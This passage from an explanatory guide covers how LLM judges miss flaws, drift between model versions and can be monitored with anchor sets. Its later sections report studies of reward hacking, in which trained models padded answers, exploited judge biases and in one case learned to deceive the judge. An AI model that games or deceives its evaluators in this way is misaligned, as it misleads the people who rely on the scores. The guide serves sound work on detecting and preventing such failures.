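A judge may also detect a flaw without lowering its score. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), an early sensitivity test, inserted errors into answers. In one experiment, an evaluator's scores did not reflect 43 of 97 errors in final answers, but its written explanations mentioned the error in 16 of those cases.

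Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for such information inside the judge. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score the SummEval summaries and recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, just before it gave a score. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict expert ratings from a few dozen features of those activations. The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 other summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

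| Criterion | Gemma 3, score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe did better in seven of eight cases, but it had an advantage because it was trained on 1,280 expert-rated summaries and the judge was given none. Fitting the judge's output to the same ratings helped but didn't close the gap. The negative results for fluency may come partly from the rubric, which penalised formatting problems even though every SummEval summary is in lower case. The experiment doesn't show that the judge uses these features when it scores a summary.

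*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports a similar gap for medical evidence. In 22 open models, a simple estimator recovered the strength of the evidence behind a claim from the model's activations (median AUROC 71.8, where 50 is chance), while the grades the models stated were no better than chance. The wording of the claims carried some of the same information, so the estimator may have relied partly on vocabulary.

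Most teams can't train a probe, but if the API reports the probability of each score, they can keep the judge's average score unrounded. Haldar and colleagues rounded each judge's average to a whole number, which may hide small differences.

### Building a test set

1. List the changes that should move the score, starting with mistakes that would harm users, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. Check that the rubric covers them.

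2. Choose about 50 answers that the judge scores well. An answer already at the bottom of the scale can't score any lower.

3. Make one edit of each kind to every answer. A program can replace a number or remove headings. If a model writes the edits, use one from a different family than the judge, and search its output for unwanted additions. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, the model kept padding sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Three revisions of the prompt didn't stop it, but a program with a list of banned phrases did. Keep the changes in length similar for both kinds of edit.

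4. Show each pair to three people in random order, without saying which version is the original. Ask which is better on the construct, or whether they are equal. Keep only the edits that most of them read as intended.

5. Have the judge score each original twice and each edited version once. Choose the smallest change in score that counts as a change, and use it for both S and R. In one audit, Hassell and colleagues treated shifts of up to one point as no change after an irrelevant edit, but counted any drop as detection after a harmful one. Under those rules, a judge whose scores randomly vary by half a point would look perfectly invariant and still "detect" about half of the degradations.

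6. Report S and R for each edit type, with the number of edits. With 50 edits, the standard error is up to 0.07. If an answer has several edits of the same kind, they aren't independent, so calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole answers.

7. If R is low, read the judge's explanations before replacing it. If they mention the flaws, try a finer scale or clearer instructions on how much to deduct. If they don't, add a specific question to the rubric. Asking about one criterion at a time may also help, since *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that checking several at once saves effort at some cost in accuracy. Measure S again after any such change, because a judge that has become more reactive to everything will also have a higher R.

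## Finding out whether the judge itself has changed

If the provider updates the judge model or a colleague edits its prompt, earlier tests of the judge's bias and sensitivity may no longer apply, and old scores may not be comparable with new ones. Judge drift is a change in the scores a judge gives to the same answers. To detect it, a team keeps an anchor set, which is a fixed set of answers that the judge rescores periodically.

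### Re-scoring stored answers

Suppose the team's old version averaged 7.4 in May and its new version averages 7.8 now. The team gives the stored answers from May to the current judge, which rates them 7.7 on average:

| | Old version's answers | New version's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in May | 7.4 | not run |
| Judge now | 7.7 | 7.8 |

The old answers haven't changed, so the rise from 7.4 to 7.7 comes from the judge or from noise. Only the remaining 0.1 points could be due to the new version. If the May judge is still available, the team can fill in the empty cell by using it to score the new version's answers. A score of 7.5 would mean that both judges rate the new version 0.1 points higher than the old one. A score of 7.3 would mean that the judge's shift depends on the answers, perhaps because the updated judge gives more credit for headings, and that the two judges rank the versions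 in opposite order.

As in the bias tests, scoring the same answers twice shows how much noise to expect. If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average change over 200 answers has a standard error of 0.07, so a shift of 0.3 is very unlikely to be chance.

The team can change one part at a time to find out whether the model, the prompt, the settings or the parser (the code that extracts the score) caused the shift. They can first run the current parser on the saved replies from May, which requires no new calls to the judge, and then run the current model with May's prompt and settings. This works only if the team kept those records. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting how many replies the parser could read and what it did with the rest.

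A hosted judge can change while its name stays the same, so *Scoring What Matters* (2026) checked the fingerprint the provider returned with every call. If the provider returns no fingerprint, tests that use an API model's outputs to detect whether it has changed also work on judges.

The old judge is sometimes no longer available when a comparison is needed. In *OneDayAgent* (2026), a paper on AI agents for long tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored a run in March but was unavailable for the final experiments in July. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the same run, the result fell from 80.39% to 77.27%. Comparing a July score with the original March score would therefore have underestimated the later system by about 3 points. The new judge was stricter partly for good reasons, such as checking that a file existed instead of relying on the agent's claim that it did.

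### How many answers to re-score

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The judges included five pairs of an older and a newer model. The table shows how the average score changed and how well each judge agreed with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily.

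| Judge change | Shift in average score | Correlation with humans | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

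All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family. Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, yet its correlation with the human scores was slightly higher. Correlation doesn't change if a judge takes the same number of points off every essay, so a team that monitors only correlation would miss such a shift. Weighted kappa does change, but it doesn't show the shift's direction or size.

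These were all changes between named models, so they don't show how often providers change a judge without announcing it. Sunkavalli checked for unannounced changes by re-scoring 12 fixed essays at temperature 0 during the study. The check revealed that the platform had withdrawn access to Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through.

Scoring 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays. If the changes on individual essays have a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error is 11 points with 20 essays and 5 with 100. On a scale from 1 to 10, a 19-point shift is about 0.17 points, which would matter to a team trying to explain a rise of 0.4. Sunkavalli averaged three scores per essay, so a team that scores each answer once may need more answers.

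A team with too many old scores to redo can estimate the shift on an anchor set and adjust the old scores by that amount. When the judge changed from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, adjustments based on 100 essays removed the false 133-point drop almost exactly on average, though any single adjustment was typically off by about 7 points. Adjusting judges to match human scores helped much less, reducing their typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays and to 160 with 100. A constant adjustment changes how strict a judge is, but it can't correct disagreements about individual essays.

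### Moved origin, changed order and lost resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which a new version can change a judge's scores. They describe a judge with this formula:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment of an answer on one criterion, such as accuracy, and each w is the weight of that criterion. The offset b makes the judge stricter or more lenient overall, and the increasing function g turns the result into a score on the scale.

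When the judge's origin moves, only b changes. Every answer's score moves in the same direction and the order stays the same, so a team can convert old scores into new ones.

A change in how a judge weights its criteria can change how it ranks answers. Suppose answer A gets 8 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, and answer B gets 7 for both. If the old judge weights accuracy at 0.8 and clarity at 0.2, both answers score 7.0. If the new judge weights the two criteria equally, A scores 5.5 and B still scores 7.0. Because the old scores were identical, no conversion of them can reproduce this difference, and the new judge has to score the answers itself.

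If the judge has lost resolution, the function g becomes nearly flat, so good and bad answers get the same score. No adjustment can recover the differences, so the team shouldn't use the new judge unless a different prompt fixes the problem.

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight judges on 348 proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. They used downloaded weights, so no provider could change the models during the study. Forty-eight of the proposals were anchors, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones. In the table, separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, in standard deviations. The last two columns give Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two sets of scores ranked the other proposals (1 means the same order). The first of these columns compares the old and new versions, and the second compares two runs of the same version.

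| Judge change | Change in average score (SD) | Separation | τ, old vs new | τ, same version twice (old; new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | +0.33 | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 | 0.70; 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | −0.11 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 | 0.70; 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | +0.45 | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34; 0.76 |

The change between Qwen versions was mostly a shift in the zero point of the scoring scale. The new version scored both the anchors and the other proposals about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently. It also separated sound anchors from flawed ones better. The ranking of the proposals differed only slightly more between versions than between two runs of the same version.

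Gemma's average score fell only slightly, and the drop could be chance. But the new version scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher. Such a change can make old scores unusable for comparison even when the new version is a better judge, as Gemma 4 apparently is. Its scores followed the human reviewers' ratings of soundness more closely than the other five judges' scores did (rank correlation 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35).

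Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores barely distinguished between them. Its higher average alone would suggest only a more lenient judge. Its written justifications were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated sound from flawed anchors better than its predecessor's count did. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the share of anchors with the most common score fell from 90% to 65%. On 48 code reviews, the same model gave its most common score only 31% of the time. The failure depended on the combination of model, prompt and task, so a team can't rely on a test that someone else ran.

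The paper also reports that 59% of the proposals in Mistral's top 30% changed with the new version. Almost all the scores were tied, so the tie-breaking rule decided most of those places, and the figure is little evidence of how the judge rated the proposals.

### An audit before switching judges

Zhang and Yang propose a check that a team can run before it adopts a new judge. Both versions score the same anchors, and the team asks three questions in order:

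| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | More than half of the scores are the same, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't use it |
| Has the order changed? | τ between the versions is lower than each version's τ with itself | Re-score the old answers or keep the old judge |
| Has the origin moved? | More than 10% of answers land on the other side of the pass mark | Adjust the old scores using the anchors |

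Checking whether the judge has changed takes about 200 calls, by one estimate. About 24 anchors were enough for judges that still worked, provided the anchors included both sound and flawed ones.

Applied strictly, the second question would require re-scoring in nearly every case. Qwen's τ between versions was below both of its same-version values, which would mean re-scoring, but the paper treats Qwen as a candidate for adjustment. τ was also lower between versions in a later test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at 0.85 on the anchors compared with 0.89 and 0.92 within versions. The thresholds fixed in advance for that test covered separation and the pass mark but not order.

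Whether a small change in ranking matters depends on how the scores are used. For Qwen, an adjustment fitted to at least 40 proposals from the main pool could correct most of the shift in the average score, but it removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores moved. Such an adjustment is good enough for comparing the average scores of two versions over 200 answers, but not for picking the ten best answers. Re-scoring needs only one call per answer, so it is the safer default for a set of a few hundred.

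The direction of the shift was unpredictable here too. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was more lenient than V4 Flash on the same anchors. A team therefore can't explain away a falling score by assuming that a newer judge is harsher.

### Whether a newer judge is more accurate

Re-scoring can show that a judge has changed, but only trusted labels can show whether it has improved. Yang and colleagues compared two series of judge upgrades on three sets of answer pairs. One series consisted of four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other of four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7.

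Only two of the 18 steps tested brought a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple tests. Both gains came from moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also improved accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena. None of the steps between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. On the 894 pairs in PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was right 76.9% of the time and the smallest 77.9%. The best judge was a different model on each of the three sets.

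Two judges can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts on many pairs. The paper's significance test, McNemar's test, compares the number of pairs that only the old judge got right with the number that only the new judge got right. If there are 40 of each, the accuracy is identical and the test finds no significant difference, even though 80 verdicts have changed. If those pairs mostly involve one product's answers, that product's win rate can change a lot. A team comparing judges should therefore report the share of changed verdicts as well as the accuracy.

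### Monitoring a judge continuously

A team that evaluates in batches can re-score its anchors with every batch, but a team that scores live traffic has to work out whether the product or the judge caused each drop in the average score. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a monitor that does this automatically.

The monitor runs two processes. The main one tracks the scores of live answers and raises an alarm if quality falls below a set level. The second tracks the judge's scores on the anchors, which have human labels. After every few live answers, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so an alarm from the second process means either the judge has changed or the alarm is false.

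With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor first computes a rescaled gap for each anchor:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the human label agree. The baseline q is the average gap when monitoring starts. The monitor then keeps a running total of evidence for each direction of change. Both totals start at 1, and each new anchor multiplies them by these factors:

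- evidence that the judge has become harsher: 1 + λ(q − g)
- evidence that the judge has become more lenient: 1 − λ(q − g)

The number λ is called the bet. The monitor sets it using earlier anchors only, and a larger bet makes the evidence grow faster when it is right and shrink faster when it is wrong. (The paper's prose appears to swap the two directions, but the formula is unambiguous. A harsher judge has a gap below the baseline, which makes q − g positive.)

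The alarm threshold is 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria the judge scores and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With one criterion and α = 0.05, the threshold is 40. Suppose the baseline is 0.50, every observed gap is now 0.40 and the bet is 1. The judge is scoring the anchors 0.2 lower than before, which would be 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Each anchor multiplies the evidence for a harsher judge by 1 + 1 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 1.1:

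| Anchors scored | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 17.4 |
| 38 | 37.4 |
| 39 | 41.1 |

The alarm sounds after 39 anchors, or 195 live answers if the monitor scores one anchor for every five. Real gaps vary, so the evidence grows more slowly. If they alternated between 0.2 and 0.6, the average would still be 0.40, but the evidence would take about 47 anchors to reach 40.

This method is called a betting e-process because the evidence behaves like a gambler's money. If the judge hasn't changed, the average factor is 1 whatever the bet, so the game is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. The method tests in two directions, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2 in 40, or 5%, no matter how often anyone checks the total.

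Ordinary significance tests don't have this property, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each extra metric does. Li repeated a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new anchor, which he describes as the usual industry practice. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the e-process.

### Deciding between the product and the judge

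A judge that becomes harsher also lowers the scores of live answers, so the main process may raise its alarm before the anchors do. The monitor therefore waits for a set number of live answers, called the guard window, before it blames the product. It returns one of three verdicts:

- **None:** neither process has raised an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchors raised an alarm before the main process did, or within the guard window after it.
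- **System:** the main process raised an alarm, and the anchors did not do so by the end of the guard window.

With a guard window of 300 answers and a main alarm at answer 700, the verdict is "judge" if the anchors raise an alarm by answer 1,000 and "system" otherwise. A longer window prevents more wrong verdicts but makes the team wait longer to learn of a real decline.

Li tested the monitor on simulated streams of 1,200 answers from HelpSteer2, with the change after answer 300. The monitor had 200 anchors and scored one for every five live answers. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, average scores rose by at most 0.07 on any criterion. The monitor returned "judge" on all 60 streams, but the median alarm came 498 answers after the change. The paper also reports a detection rate of 97%, probably because two of the 60 alarms were false alarms before the change.

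In this test, the judge's leniency couldn't have caused a wrong "system" verdict, because the main process reacts only to falling scores. A harder test kept the same judge model but gave it a stricter prompt. In 60 streams only the judge changed, and in another 60 the product also got worse. Li's rule counts "judge" as the correct verdict in both cases. With a guard window of 50, the verdict was "judge" on 91 of the 120 streams. With a window of 300, it was "judge" on 110 and "system" on the other 10. On a second dataset, of summaries, the stricter prompt lowered scores more and the monitor was right on all 120.

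The monitor needs enough anchors to keep up with the main process. In a test with a large artificial shift, Li cut the set to 50 anchors and scored one for every 20 live answers. The monitor then wrongly reported a product change in 48 of the 60 streams where only the judge had changed, compared with none under the original settings. The full setup cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every live answer, because a cheap judge scored most of them. The anchors accounted for less than a third of that cost.

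The false-alarm guarantee assumes the team knows the baseline exactly. This was true in the simulation because the scores came from a stored file. A live judge varies from run to run, so a baseline from a single pass is slightly off, and a monitor that runs long enough will report that error as drift. Scoring every anchor several times at the start reduces the problem.

### Limits of anchor sets

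Anchors reveal drift only on the kind of answers they contain. In Zhang and Yang's comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on the 220 other proposals. The two versions disagreed about whether a proposal passed on 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the rest. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift. An anchor set should therefore resemble the team's real answers in topic, length and quality. Li's monitor pools all topics, so it could miss a judge that has become harsher only on coding questions.

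An anchor set of old answers becomes less representative as the judged models improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers to mathematics problems by older, weaker models. All the judges were less accurate on answers by newer, stronger models. Training on the newer answers improved accuracy, so outdated training examples explain part of the drop, though errors by strong models may also be harder to spot. Re-scoring the anchor set would show no change in such a judge, even though it is less accurate on the newer answers.

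*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge drift" for this second problem, in which a judge that hasn't changed agrees less with people because the cases have changed. Detecting it requires human labels on fresh answers. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people rate a new sample of about 300 texts every week. The judge passes if it does about as well as the individual raters, so a week of difficult texts doesn't count against it. At three or more ratings per text, this takes at least 900 ratings a week, which few teams can afford.

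Detecting a change in the judge is much cheaper because it doesn't strictly need human labels. In Li's formula, the human score for an anchor never changes, so any shift in the average gap between human and judge scores comes from the judge. A team would see the same shift by comparing the judge's scores with its earlier scores on the same anchors. The team needs labels to tell whether the new judge's scores are closer to human scores or further from them, but it can wait to collect them until it has found a change.

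Human labels can also vary over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher's two ratings agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means identical ratings). Average ratings rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. When a team replaces old anchors, it should include some of them in the new set for people to relabel. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a rise in ratings comes from the new answers or from more generous raters.

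The judge and the product may also change at the same time. Li's monitor is designed to return "judge" in that case, because scores from a changed judge can't support a verdict on the product. A real decline in the product can therefore go unnoticed. After any "judge" verdict, the team should have the current judge score a sample of stored answers from before the alarm and a sample of recent answers to similar prompts. If the recent answers score lower, the product has probably got worse as well.

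## What happens when a model is trained against the score

A judge's errors can become more common once a team trains a model on its scores, even if the judge never changes. Suppose a judge gives 9 out of 10 to a kind of padded answer that deserves 4, and one answer in 200 is of this kind. The error adds only 5/200, or 0.025 points, to the average score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Padded answers score well, so their share grows, which researchers call reward hacking. If their share reaches 60%, the same error adds 3 points to the average score.

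Selecting answers by score has a milder effect than training against it. Suppose answer quality and the judge's error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring of 16 answers will score about 2.5 points above average, but only half of that gain comes from higher quality. Repeated selection can do more damage. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a finding that when a model keeps revising its work for an evaluator, the score can rise while quality falls.

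A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how accurate it will be once a model is trained against its score. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the first flaw a model exploited was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it.

### Length growth

The best-documented example is answers getting longer. Early preference training used a reward model, which learns from choices between pairs of answers how to score a single answer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B this way on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

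One study measured how much of the reward gain from training came from longer answers by sorting answers into 20-token bins and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so about 2% of the gain was not due to length. That share was 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but the share was still 15% in a second run that kept the model closer to its starting point.

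Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. LLM annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The annotators' own bias toward length can't fully explain this result, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model were longer (141 tokens, compared with 118) but were preferred only 48% of the time. Training on length apparently also made the answers more descriptive.

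Training also lengthens newer models' answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A length-aware method raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while answers stayed near their original length, at 1,178 tokens, so a higher score didn't require longer answers. In two matched runs from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 with a fixed reward, but only from 553 to 648 with a reward that was repeatedly refitted during training.

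The reward isn't always the cause of such growth. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the formula used to update the model can itself favour a certain length.

### Training on an LLM judge's rubric scores

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better judge solves the problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using rubric scores from either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120b as the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers but had no influence on training.

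With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Early in the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39% of the rubric criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly started to credit. Later they rejected 65%. With GPT-OSS-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Scores on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, also separated the two medical runs:

| Training step | HealthBench score, GPT-4o-mini as judge | HealthBench score, GPT-OSS-120b as judge |
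|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

GPT-4o-mini's own scores gave no reason to stop at step 200, because they were still at or near their peak at the end.

The run with the better judge had a different problem. Its average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain and less than 9% for correctness or things to avoid, so adding material usually raised the score. But the comparison without the rubric was not neutral, because its prompt asked for a conciseness score and told the judges to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several mistakes. There were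 no human ratings to settle which model's answers were better.

A held-out LLM judge can fail too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120b. A 14-billion-parameter judge agreed closely with it on fixed answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88). But GPT-OSS-120b's scores eventually fell for every model trained on judges that didn't reason before scoring, and larger judges only delayed the decline. Models trained on the best reasoning judges kept scoring well with GPT-OSS-120b, but at least one had learned to deceive it, and it also deceived GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 outputs they read, so measuring repetition across answers would probably have revealed it too.

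### What divergence looks like

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to separate test questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a science run, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The paper notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with reward models in 2023.

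If Claude were stricter by a fixed amount, its curve would be lower but have the same shape. A bias against some feature could change the shape, though, because its effect grows as the feature becomes more common. For example, if Claude unfairly marked down long answers, its scores would fall as answers got longer, even if they were just as good. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out from the curves, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

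A team can plot similar curves by having each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) answer the same prompts. Suppose its run looks like this, with self-repetition measured on the first 100 words of each answer so that length doesn't affect it:

| Step | Judge score | Facts correct | Median words | Self-repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 71% | 150 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 75% | 170 | 1.3 |
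| 200 | 8.2 | 77% | 190 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 8.6 | 76% | 310 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 9.0 | 71% | 520 | 4.1 |

The judge's score rises steadily throughout. After step 200, the values in the other three columns all change direction or start changing faster, so the team should pause the run and compare answers from steps 200 and 300. The fact test is the held-out check here. Human ratings can also serve as one, but raters need time to verify claims because preference-trained models can persuade people to accept wrong answers, according to evidence cited in the 2025 survey.

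Reward hacking can start late in training, so its absence early on is little reassurance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. The researchers counted exploitation as having started once the gap between biased and unbiased rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold.

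Outside such an experiment, no one knows which feature to count, so a team needs several different metrics and should react to a rise or a fall in any of them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for example, describes a run in which answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning signal based on the trained model's probabilities. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. A shrinking gap suggests that the model has learned to answer as if the rubric were always in its prompt. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so the team could have used it to decide when to stop training without any calls to the panel.

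### When a metric becomes part of the reward

The obvious remedy for overlong answers is to penalise length in the reward. This may improve the answers, but it removes most of length's value as a warning that the model is exploiting the judge. Padding makes answers longer when there is no penalty, but under a penalty length can stay flat either because the model has stopped exploiting the judge or because it has found a judge error it can exploit without writing more.

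In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), training against a small LLM judge produced overlong, repetitive replies, and adding a length term to the reward led to other reward hacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated surface features, correcting one bias shifts the optimization pressure to others.

Penalties can also hurt quality. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, one penalty shortened dialogue answers from 94 tokens to 72, but LLM annotators preferred them to the answers from ordinary training only 44% of the time. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty did not raise the reward.

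Choosing a checkpoint by a metric also makes that metric less reliable. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and their held-out scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.19 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this bias, but not errors caused by a flaw in the metric. A team should therefore keep at least one metric and one set of prompts out of both training and selection.

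### Simple generators that beat generative perplexity

Judge-free metrics can fail under optimisation as well. Generative perplexity is a standard metric for diffusion language models, which refine many words of a text in parallel instead of writing them one at a time. A fixed model, typically GPT-2 large, computes the perplexity of the generated texts, and lower is supposed to be better. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that it mixes two things:

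ln(generative perplexity) = (entropy of the generator + divergence from GPT-2) / text length

The entropy measures how varied the generator's texts are, and the divergence measures how far their distribution is from GPT-2's. A generator can therefore improve its score by becoming less varied. It gets the best possible score by always writing the single text to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability.

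Researchers often report word entropy, the variety of words within each text, as a safeguard. Franca and Tong built four generators that need no training and write nonsense. One of them, Periodic-400, lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and then starts again, so all its texts are identical. The table compares it with real web text and some trained models. The last two columns are ratings from pairwise comparisons, on separate scales:

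| Source | Generative perplexity | Word entropy | MAUVE | Nemotron rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 | 2553 | 1555 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 | 2026 | 1594 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 5.20 | 0.862 | 1817 | 1628 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 | 1691 | 1459 |
| SEDD | 110.0 | 5.62 | 0.780 | 1477 | 1349 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 | 679 | not rated |

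Periodic-400 had a better perplexity than 11 of the 12 trained models and the highest word entropy of all. Lists of other lengths had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far better than real text. All four constructed generators scored 0.010 or less on MAUVE and failed on the other distribution-based metrics too.

Nine people made 300 comparisons of 35-word openings from the trained models and real text. Across the 12 trained models, ratings from the LLM judge Nemotron had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings. Another judge, MiniMax-M3, showed almost no correlation, probably because it picked no winner in 93% of its comparisons. The published figures also give a correlation of 0.66 for generative perplexity and 0.39 for MAUVE, though 12 models are too few to rank the metrics reliably. Generative perplexity tracked human judgments of fluency about as well as the best LLM judge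 did, but it stopped doing so when generators were built to exploit it.

The raters saw only short openings and couldn't notice a lack of variety across texts, so MAUVE's lower correlation doesn't make it a worse metric. LLM judges have the same limitation. Any average of single-text scores is highest when a generator writes only its best-scoring text. Nemotron ranked CoBit-M third among the trained models, although CoBit-M's texts overlapped with one another far more than any other trained model's.

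Dividing generative perplexity by a measure of variety across texts removes Periodic-400's advantage, but a generator that copies the first half of each text into the second half then scores better than every trained diffusion model. Franca and Tong recommend reporting several kinds of metric together and checking that any new metric ranks such generators last. A team can run a similar check by pairing one canned answer with all 200 of its prompts. If none of the team's metrics shows a problem, they would also miss a model that had collapsed onto a template.

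## Reading a disagreement between the judge and the metrics

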